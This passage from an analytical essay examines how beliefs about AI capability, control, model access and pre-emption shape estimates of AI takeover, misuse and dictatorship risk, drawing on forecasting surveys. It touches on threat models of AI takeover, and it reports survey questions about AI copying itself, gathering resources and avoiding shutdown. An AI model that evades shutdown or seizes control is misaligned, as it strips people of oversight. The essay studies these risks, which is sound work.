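Control may also hold for weaker AI and fail for stronger AI. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can control superintelligence permanently and still worry a lot about dictators, because a dictator might take power using AI that is just good enough to replace his soldiers. He would have plenty of time to do this if superintelligence arrived ten years after that level of AI, but probably not if it arrived ten weeks after. The two fears therefore conflict most for people who expect very fast progress.

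### Who has access

Releasing a model's weights gives more people the means to misuse it, while keeping the weights private concentrates power in whoever holds them. Someone who expects companies to release the weights of powerful models should therefore worry more about terrorists and less about a single company or government having AI that nobody else can match.

Refusals show the danger of open release most clearly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the ones SaferAI gave it. Even if Z.ai trained a later version to refuse, it couldn't force people who had already downloaded the old one to switch.

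A discovery announced in December 2026 shows the problem with restricting access. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

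If the companies had published their methods, criminals and hostile states could have started work on attacks before anyone had time to switch to the new standards. Because they didn't, two companies and one government know about flaws in systems that everyone else relies on, and outsiders have to trust them not to exploit those flaws. The case for secrecy looks strong here, but the same reasoning would apply to a long series of discoveries, and whoever kept them all secret would become very powerful.

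In this case, moving everyone to the new standards would reduce both dangers. Knowledge of the old weaknesses would then be far less useful to thieves and to the people who now hold it. It might still have some use, because somebody may have recorded encrypted messages years earlier and kept them. The companies say they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. They also note that researchers outside American labs may make the same discovery.

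How long a company can keep an ability to itself depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the average lag in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

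The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older models.

| Ability | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
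|---|---|---|---|
| General | Average, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | Leading models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

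These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI found no narrowing in general ability. Comparisons with released models also leave out models that companies have not yet released, and unreleased models found the weaknesses in cryptography. The lag behind the best existing AI is therefore probably longer than any of these figures.

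Even so, restricting a model seems to delay the spread of its abilities by months rather than decades. Uren (2026) reached a similar conclusion about hacking in a cybersecurity newsletter. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people, and he agreed.

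A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could work out the flaws from the fixes. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best models at hacking, but that lag didn't protect users who were still waiting for the update. Restricting the best models gives defenders several months to find flaws first, but the benefit is lost if the fixes take longer than that to reach users.

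### When open and restricted access both make things worse

The present situation combines some of the risks of open release with some of the risks of restriction. A few companies have the best models to themselves, and everybody else can download something nearly as good a few months later. Both kinds of risk can rise with capability in this situation. If open models stay six months behind the best ones, they will still become more useful to terrorists every year as the best models improve.

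The leaders' advantage can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, six months of progress adds about 0.28 units of capability. At five times that pace, six months would add about 1.4 units, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A company with a lead that large might have a real chance of overpowering its rivals. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has reason to worry more about both terrorists and powerful insiders, even if she expects no change in what companies release.

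Theft can also raise both risks. If criminals steal the weights of a private model, they can remove its refusals, and the company still has its copy. The public gains none of the benefits of openness, such as independent research on the model. Good security prevents theft but also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the company is doing.

Open release may also do less to spread power than its supporters hope. Anyone can download the weights, but only a few companies and governments have enough chips to run a million copies. A terrorist may need only one copy, while a coup or a war might require a great many. If so, open release would increase the danger from terrorists and do little to stop anyone from seizing power.

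This opposition matters less for uniform estimates than it seems to, because terrorism and dictatorship both usually count as misuse. Suppose two people agree that terrorism has an 8% chance and an AI-backed dictatorship 2% if companies release powerful models, and that the chances are 3% and 7% if companies restrict them. One is sure companies will release their models and the other is sure they won't. If the two harms can't both happen, each person puts the chance of misuse at 10%. Their disagreement would appear only in a survey that asked about terrorism and dictatorship separately.

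Access also affects misalignment. Nobody can recall or repair a downloaded model if it turns out to have bad aims, and some people will run it unsupervised. But open weights also let researchers outside the big companies look for bad aims and ways to prevent them. Expecting open release should raise estimates for terrorism, and it should raise estimates for misalignment too if the first effect is larger, or lower them if the second is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the overall effect on takeover and misuse is uncertain, but that the two risks probably trade off in some realistic situations.

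### Which catastrophe comes first

If an AI system takes over the world in 2035, no human dictator can do it in 2040. When each catastrophe would permanently rule out the others, anything that makes one more likely to happen early makes the others less likely.

Suppose two such harms have constant yearly hazards, h₁ and h₂. A hazard is the rate at which a harm occurs while neither has happened yet. The chance that the first harm happens within T years, before the second can prevent it, is:

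h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × (1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂) × T))

The part in the right-hand brackets is the chance that at least one of the harms arrives in time, and the fraction is the chance that the first harm is the one that gets there first. These are the results over 20 years for several pairs of hazards:

| Yearly hazard of A | Yearly hazard of B | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
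| 1% | 5% | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| 2% | 2% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.97% | 4.85% |

In the second row, harm B's hazard is five times as high as in the first, and the chance of harm A drops from 16.5% to 11.6% even though A's own hazard is unchanged. In the third row, both hazards are twice as high as in the first, and both chances rise. A belief that raises every hazard by the same factor always raises every estimate, even when the harms exclude each other.

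The effect almost disappears when the risks are small. In the last row, multiplying the hazard of B by five lowers the chance of A only from 0.99% to 0.97%. B can prevent A only in the few futures where B happens, and in those it arrives on average about halfway through the period, when A has already had half its time. So when the chance of B is small, the proportional reduction in the chance of A is about half the chance of B. For example, a 4% chance of B reduces a 10% chance of A by about 2%, to 9.8%.

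Ruth's estimates for takeover, dictatorship and catastrophic rivalry are 20%, 15% and 15%. If each harm would rule out the other two and all hazard rates are constant, takeover would have a 24.2% chance in the absence of the other two, and dictatorship and catastrophic rivalry would each have an 18.8% chance in the same circumstances. Pre-emption therefore lowers each of her estimates by about four percentage points. Owen's estimates would rise only from 1% to 1.01%. Pre-emption therefore narrows the gap between them slightly, but the effect is far too small to reverse it.

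The fact that some harms exclude each other matters much more for people who think one catastrophe is almost certain. The probabilities of such harms can't total more than 100%, so someone who puts takeover at 90% can give dictatorship at most 10%, which is less than Ruth gives it. The people most pessimistic about misalignment should therefore give lasting dictatorship a lower probability than more moderate pessimists, unless they think a dictatorship could come first and then end in a takeover.

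Capability can also lower an estimate through pre-emption if it affects the harms very unequally. Suppose the hazards of takeover and dictatorship both start at 1% a year, and greater capability raises the first to 10% and the second to only 1.2%. Over 20 years, the chance of dictatorship falls from 16.5% to 9.6%, even though its hazard has risen. But the chance of takeover in this example is 80%, and when the total risk is modest, even a very unequal effect would make little difference.

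Most harms don't rule out others so completely. A terrorist attack that killed a million people would leave AI companies in business. Governments might respond by strictly controlling AI, making a takeover less likely, or by racing to build military AI, making it more likely. A war could destroy chip factories and delay every other danger by ten years. Someone who expects societies to learn from disasters should think an early catastrophe makes later ones less likely, while someone who expects panic should think it makes them more likely.

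The danger can also end without a catastrophe, for instance if countries agree on reliable controls. If each hazard is 1% a year, each harm has a 16.5% chance of happening when the dangerous period lasts 20 years and a 4.8% chance when it lasts 5. Two people who agree about every hazard may therefore disagree about every risk, with one person's estimates all higher because that person expects the danger to last longer.

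The effect of pre-emption also depends on how forecasters interpret the question. Some may estimate the chance that a dictator takes over, and others the chance that one would take over if nothing else happened first. Pre-emption lowers only the first estimate.

### How strong the links are

Control is the strongest of these links. In the two-future model, the person who expects more capable AI has the higher misuse estimate unless her confidence in control is lower by a larger factor than the one separating their capability estimates. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Ruth gives highly capable AI an 80% chance and Owen gives it 2%. If Owen is 90% confident that people would control it, Ruth's misuse estimate is lower than his only if her confidence is below 2.25%. When capability estimates are closer, ordinary differences in confidence are enough to reverse the order. Someone who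 gives capable AI a 60% chance and is 30% confident in control puts misuse at 3.6% and takeover at 8.4%. Someone who gives it a 30% chance and is 70% confident puts misuse at 4.2% and takeover at 1.8%.

Confidence in control can change the takeover estimate by a much larger factor than the misuse estimate. Suppose two people both give capable AI a 60% chance, but one is 50% confident that people will control it and the other is 99% confident. The first puts misuse and takeover at 6% each. The second puts misuse at 11.9% and takeover at 0.12%. The second person's misuse estimate is about twice as high as the first's, but their takeover estimate is fifty times lower. Most of the disagreement between those who are fairly optimistic about control and those who are extremely optimistic should therefore appear in their takeover estimates.

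Access is the second-strongest reason these risks stay opposed. Its effect depends on beliefs about which models companies will release, how well they guard the rest, how quickly others catch up and how many chips a dangerous project needs. These beliefs can strongly affect the balance between terrorism and dictatorship, but one risk rises as the other falls, so the changes partly cancel within a single estimate for misuse. Pre-emption is the weakest reason unless the total risk is large, and its effect depends on the order of events and on whether people could recover from the first disaster.

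Other beliefs move estimates of these risks in the same direction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that competition between companies or states makes both takeover and misuse more likely, because it encourages everyone to be reckless. They suggest measures that could reduce both risks, including independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on who is buying large amounts of computing power. They expect social arrangements to matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, since a sufficiently powerful AI system could override such arrangements. They would matter a great deal for a slow takeover, in which people gradually hand over control.

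Trust in governments could therefore hide the effect of confidence in control, even among people who agree about capability. Suppose four people all give capable AI a 60% chance. Two are 30% confident in control and two are 70% confident, and only one person in each pair expects good government to prevent some of both harms. The correlation between the four people's misuse and takeover estimates is −0.23 if those who trust government expect it to prevent half of each harm, and +0.25 if they expect it to prevent three-quarters.

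## How closely people's risk estimates move together

Ruth and Owen are invented, so we still need evidence that real people's estimates are uniformly high or low. To get it, researchers have to ask the same people about several dangers.

### AI, pandemics and nuclear war

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, biological risks or nuclear weapons. All estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause human extinction by 2100, or a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They first answered alone, then revised their answers in teams.

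The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that estimates were highly correlated across topics, but it doesn't give a coefficient. People who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons.

Beliefs about AI capability can explain only part of the correlation between people's risk estimates. Powerful AI might make nuclear war more likely, but people also disagree about nuclear war for reasons unrelated to AI, such as how well deterrence works, and those disagreements weaken the correlation. Suppose that beliefs about AI capability contribute a standard deviation of one percentage point to people's nuclear estimates, and unrelated beliefs contribute three. If capability is the only link between nuclear and AI estimates, their correlation can't be higher than about 0.32.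 A higher correlation would suggest that something broader than AI capability affects both.

Pandemics are a weaker test, because AI could help people engineer them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this point but adds that beliefs about seemingly unrelated kinds of catastrophe were also highly correlated, which a general tendency to worry would easily explain.

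However, the gap between specialists and superforecasters doesn't look like general worry. These are the typical estimates that Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
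| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The specialists' estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war, but the two groups agree about natural causes. Karger had thought that specialists might be more worried about everything, and he takes this agreement as evidence that they aren't.

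The last row may be weaker evidence about general worry than it seems. Scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters who know the figure have little room to be pessimistic or optimistic. General worry might affect only the estimates that people can't check against a record. Two groups can also have the same typical estimate even if the most worried people in each group are worried about everything.

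Karger suggests that how fragile people think the world is may be another common cause. Someone who thinks that governments regulate badly and rarely cooperate has reason to expect trouble from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Karger would like to know whether people who worry about AI also think the Cold War came close to nuclear catastrophe. People can defend a belief about the Cold War with evidence, unlike a general sense of worry.

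A belief that societies are fragile should also affect estimates for some natural disasters, which complicates the test that uses volcanoes. Someone with this belief has reason to expect more deaths from each eruption, but not more eruptions. A survey could therefore ask separately how likely a huge eruption is and how many people it would kill. General worry could raise both answers, while a belief in fragility should raise only the second.

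Participants in the tournament estimated the risk from AI as a single danger, so their answers can't show whether people who fear an AI takeover also fear dictators who use AI.

### What expert averages leave out

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and the experts could see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

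MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of estimates aren't comparable.

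Averages can't show whether the same people gave high estimates for every risk, so the results don't establish that AI experts are uniformly pessimistic. Suppose two of four experts give each of two risks a 20% chance and the other two give each risk no chance. Both averages are 10%, and the correlation between estimates of the two risks is +1. If two experts instead give the first risk a 20% chance and the second no chance, and the other two do the opposite, both averages are still 10% but the correlation is −1.

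The averages in this survey also come from different groups of experts, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. If so, the average for every risk could be high even if no single expert was worried about all of them.

All the experts answered one question covering all 24 risks, but they only chose the three that concerned them most. An expert who was very worried about every risk could have chosen the same three as one who was mildly concerned about a few. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the correlation between ratings of any two risks among the experts who rated both, though some pairs may have too few raters for this to be useful.

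The averages also don't show how likely it is that at least one of the catastrophes will happen. With 18 catastrophes at a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they could only happen all together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this, but they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The survey does provide evidence of another common cause. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, they expected less severe harm from all 24. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, from 17% to 9% for misalignment, and from 17% to 7% for competition between developers or states. So if two people agree about capability but only one expects a serious response, that person's estimates could be uniformly lower. The experts may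 have imagined different responses, though, because Saeri and colleagues described the efforts only briefly.

### Tools and agents

Disagreement about what kind of thing AI will be could also divide people into groups. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters.

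People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

These camps divide mainly over control. An AI system could be extremely capable and still have an off switch that worked. But beliefs about capability are part of the pattern too. Field found that 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and that this belief was highly correlated with others. The AI safety researchers in the sample differed from the academics on both subjects:

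| Statement | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 |

Only 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, so their averages are imprecise.

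The tool camp's confidence that AI can be controlled is a reason to worry more about dictators using it, so it would be strange for these people to dismiss catastrophic risks in general. Some may have taken the statement about catastrophic risks to refer only to runaway AI. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the danger came from slow structural harms rather than rogue AI. These two people may well rate some risks high and others low, but the survey had no separate ratings for misuse, misalignment and structural risk that could confirm it.

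The sample may also exaggerate the division. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to reply than those with moderate views of both control and catastrophe.

Field also gave each respondent one of four texts to read, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress, and found no clear change in beliefs. Field interprets this as a sign of stable worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

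### Surveys that separate AI risks

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several routes was to have led to it, including takeover by a superintelligent system, war and misuse.

This question is good for comparing routes but removes most of the difference between someone like Ruth and someone like Owen. If Ruth's three outcomes exclude each other, her estimates of 20%, 15% and 15% become 40%, 30% and 30% once she assumes that one of them has happened. Owen's three estimates each rise from 1% to about 33%. Ruth would then seem slightly less worried than Owen about dictators, although she thinks an AI-backed dictatorship is 15 times as likely as he does.

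*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer to supporting the defence. US registered voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. The voters thought the scenarios more likely than the experts did, but the two groups largely agreed on how the scenarios ranked by likelihood. Both considered existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely than economic or ethical ones.

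The impact ratings formed four clusters of related scenarios, and most of these clusters also appeared in both groups' likelihood ratings. A single common cause would not by itself produce several separate clusters, so some scenarios must be linked in other ways, perhaps because they overlap or because people think one would lead to another. A common cause could still affect all the scenarios. People could give generally high or low estimates of AI risk and still have opinions about privacy and surveillance that are especially closely related.

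Another American survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), found very consistent attitudes. It asked whether future advances in AI would have a negative or positive impact on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.92. If r is the average correlation between two answers and k is the number of questions, and answers to each question vary equally, then:

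alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five questions, an alpha of 0.92 gives an average correlation of about 0.7.

A correlation of 0.7 suggests that many people have an attitude to AI as a whole and apply it to each question. Some respondents may also have hurried through the survey and given similar ratings to all five items. Beliefs about capability don't readily explain the correlation, because someone who expected very capable AI might be gloomy about jobs and hopeful about healthcare.

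A high correlation between risk estimates can hide people who don't fit the pattern. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* criticises earlier research for looking almost entirely at relationships between variables across whole populations, which can miss groups with distinct combinations of concerns. For example, most people in a survey might give uniformly high or low estimates while a minority fear corporations but not runaway AI. The capability defence could then be right about the majority without applying to the minority.

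### General worry

Lennart Sjöberg argued that people differ in their general sensitivity to risk, which researchers can measure by averaging a person's ratings of many hazards. In a model he published in 2000, three factors together accounted for roughly 30–40% of the variation in how risky people thought a hazard was: this general sensitivity, their attitude to the hazard, and their specific fear of it. General sensitivity accounted for only part of that share, so the estimates of someone who tends to worry could still depend mostly on other things.

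Sjöberg's approach, like any measure of general worry, also has the problem that a high average may come from temperament or from a reasonable belief. That belief could be about how badly societies handle danger, or about AI capability if AI could make several of the hazards worse.

People's feelings about a technology can also influence their judgements of it. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues examined why people tend to think that technologies with large benefits have small risks, even though a powerful technology can easily have both large benefits and large risks. When students had to answer quickly, the inverse relationship between their risk and benefit ratings became stronger, as we would expect if people rely on an overall good or bad feeling when they have no time to think.

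In another experiment, students read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Some texts described only the benefits, as either high or low, and others described only the risks. Information about one often changed students' ratings of the other in the opposite direction, so learning of large benefits made a technology seem safer. Efendić and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found a similar pattern.

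Someone who expects AI to become very capable can fear a takeover and still hope that AI will help fight tuberculosis. These experiments suggest that people who simply dislike AI tend to expect large risks and small benefits. The consistent answers about jobs and healthcare in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* fit the second pattern better.

It is unclear how far this research applies to forecasters. Finucane's students made quick judgements, while the tournament's participants had months, wrote down their reasons and could win money. Dislike of AI also can't directly explain why people with high estimates of AI risk had high estimates for nuclear war. Explaining that link would require a broader tendency, like the one Sjöberg described, or a broader belief, such as Karger's example of fragility.

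Worry may also result from high estimates. Someone who studies AI and concludes that it will probably end in disaster may become anxious, and then find pandemics and nuclear war more frightening. Ruth's estimate for a volcanic eruption might rise in this way even if her worry about AI began with careful reasoning about capability.

### How surveys can create uniform estimates

People's habits with numbers can make their estimates look uniformly high or low. Two people might both consider takeover, nuclear extinction and a fatal pandemic extremely unlikely, but one might write 1% for each and the other 0.001%. The first would seem a thousand times as worried about all three, although both meant much the same thing.

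The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. In the online discussion of the tournament, an employee of the institute suggested that wording mattered less for the participants, because most specialists had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would make a big difference to estimates of AI risk. If wording affected everyone equally, it would only change the overall level of the estimates. It would make some people's estimates consistently higher than others' across the dangers only if it affected some people more than others and had a similar effect for each danger.

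Combining two groups in one sample can also create a correlation. Suppose half the people in a sample are specialists and half are superforecasters. Each specialist's estimates for AI and nuclear war are equally likely to be 4% or 8%, and each superforecaster's are equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Within each group, a person's two estimates are unrelated. Across the whole sample the correlation is 0.62, because specialists have higher estimates for both dangers. A correlation across all the tournament's participants could therefore come partly from differences between the two groups.

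One possibility, argued in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, is that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are unusually likely to study them and become experts. There seems to be no similar reason for people who are too optimistic about catastrophes to become superforecasters, and those who are too optimistic about everything will learn from their mistakes.

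This account is plausible for the specialists, but the argument about superforecasters is weaker. They learn from questions that resolve within a year or two, and hardly any of those concern catastrophes. A forecaster who puts the chance of a global catastrophe far too low can go decades without finding out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no consistent link in the tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and views of long-term risk.

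People also choose whether to take part in a study and whether to finish it. In the tournament, 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this probably made little difference to the results, because the people who stayed hardly changed their estimates. He thinks the way the specialists were recruited is a better criticism. They were a convenience sample, and younger than most people would expect experts to be. Some of the experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues nominated themselves, and those who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

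People may also adopt a group's whole set of views. About 42% of the tournament's specialists, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who joins such a group might adopt all of its fears without being prone to worry. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it, as we might expect if they mostly discuss AI with people who agree with them. But people also join groups because they already share their concerns, and members don't always adopt the group's best-known estimates. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, put the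 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction alone at about five times that.

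## How much of the pattern beliefs about capability explain

The defence works only if people disagree more about how capable AI will become than about what a given level of capability would lead to. One way to test this is to ask the same people to estimate the risk twice, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports such a survey, which LEAP ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. An AI catastrophe in this survey is one in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. These are the median expert's forecasts:

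| Outcome | After slow progress | After rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| US cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

These experts think capability matters much more for catastrophes than for cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects that figure to more than double by 2031 even if AI progress is slow. Criminals don't need very capable AI to commit fraud. Many respondents expect most of the growth to come from deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, which criminals can already produce.

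The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, and the median expert expects the number to stay at about two. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them, and a 5% chance that at least three will. The panel made no matching forecast for slow progress, so we can't calculate a ratio. Democracies can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI, which should make this risk less sensitive to AI capability than the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI.

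Faster AI progress seems to change these experts' estimates of other dangers very little. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, the typical expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. Assuming AI's part is 2%, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for other causes. These figures are rough because medians don't combine exactly. But if they are about right, beliefs about capability can't easily explain why people in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI also gave high estimates for nuclear war. However, some LEAP forecasters thought AI was becoming entangled with every other danger. They may have counted a nuclear war that AI provoked as an AI catastrophe, while people in the tournament could have counted it under nuclear weapons.

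### How much disagreement this allows

Among people who accept these medians, different beliefs about progress by 2030 can make estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differ by at most a factor of five, from 2% to 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't make this calculation itself. But Ruth's estimates are 15 to 20 times Owen's.

Few people are certain how fast AI will progress, so the realistic spread in risk estimates is smaller. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a 10% to 30% chance. If we count moderate progress as slow, their catastrophe estimates would range only from 2.8% to 4.4%. That range is only a rough guide to what they believe, because LEAP asked them to predict how the panel would later judge progress. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that this isn't the same as giving a probability, and the Institute changed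 its description.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists directly for the probabilities of similar scenarios. The middle half gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, which would make the catastrophe estimate range from 2.5% to 3.6%. They disagreed more about slow progress, giving it between 16.8% and 60%. If moderate progress were as dangerous as rapid progress, that disagreement would make the estimate range from 5.2% to 8.7%. So the second premise, that people differ about capability, is true, but the higher estimate is less than twice the lower one under either assumption about moderate progress.

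Actual estimates differ by much more than that. In the 2022 tournament, which defined a catastrophe in almost the same way, the median estimate was 2% for superforecasters and 12% for specialists. Using LEAP's medians, the superforecasters would have to be nearly certain of slow progress to arrive at 2%, and the specialists would reach only 10% even if they were completely certain of rapid progress. Individual estimates presumably varied more than these two medians. Across LEAP's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts.

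However, the fivefold limit applies only to beliefs about progress by 2030. AI could improve slowly until then and still become extremely capable by 2050. Suppose that after slow progress, AI has a one in five chance of eventually becoming as dangerous as in the rapid scenario, and a four in five chance of never becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk given slow progress is then 2%, which matches the median expert's estimate. But someone who was sure that AI would stay weak all century would put the risk at zero, so the fivefold limit would not apply. A fair test of the third premise also has to measure beliefs about capability over the same period as the harm.

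### Two camps that agree about powerful AI

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked about risk over the whole century. They had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Half were sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other half were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, all of whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

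Neither camp moved far towards the other. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave it 20%, about 167 times as much. Here are the camps' median answers to some other questions:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
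| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

By the first measure, beliefs about capability explain none of the disagreement. The sceptics thought powerful AI was slightly more likely than the concerned camp did. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, the median estimate of its probability given powerful AI is about 0.13% among the sceptics and about 23% in the concerned camp. The third premise is therefore false for these people and this definition of capability.

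The camps disagree widely about when AI will become the main force, which would require it to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned camp's median date is well before 2100, and the sceptics' is three and a half centuries after 2100. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". A researcher who measured only this belief might conclude that the camps disagree about risk because they disagree about how powerful AI will become.

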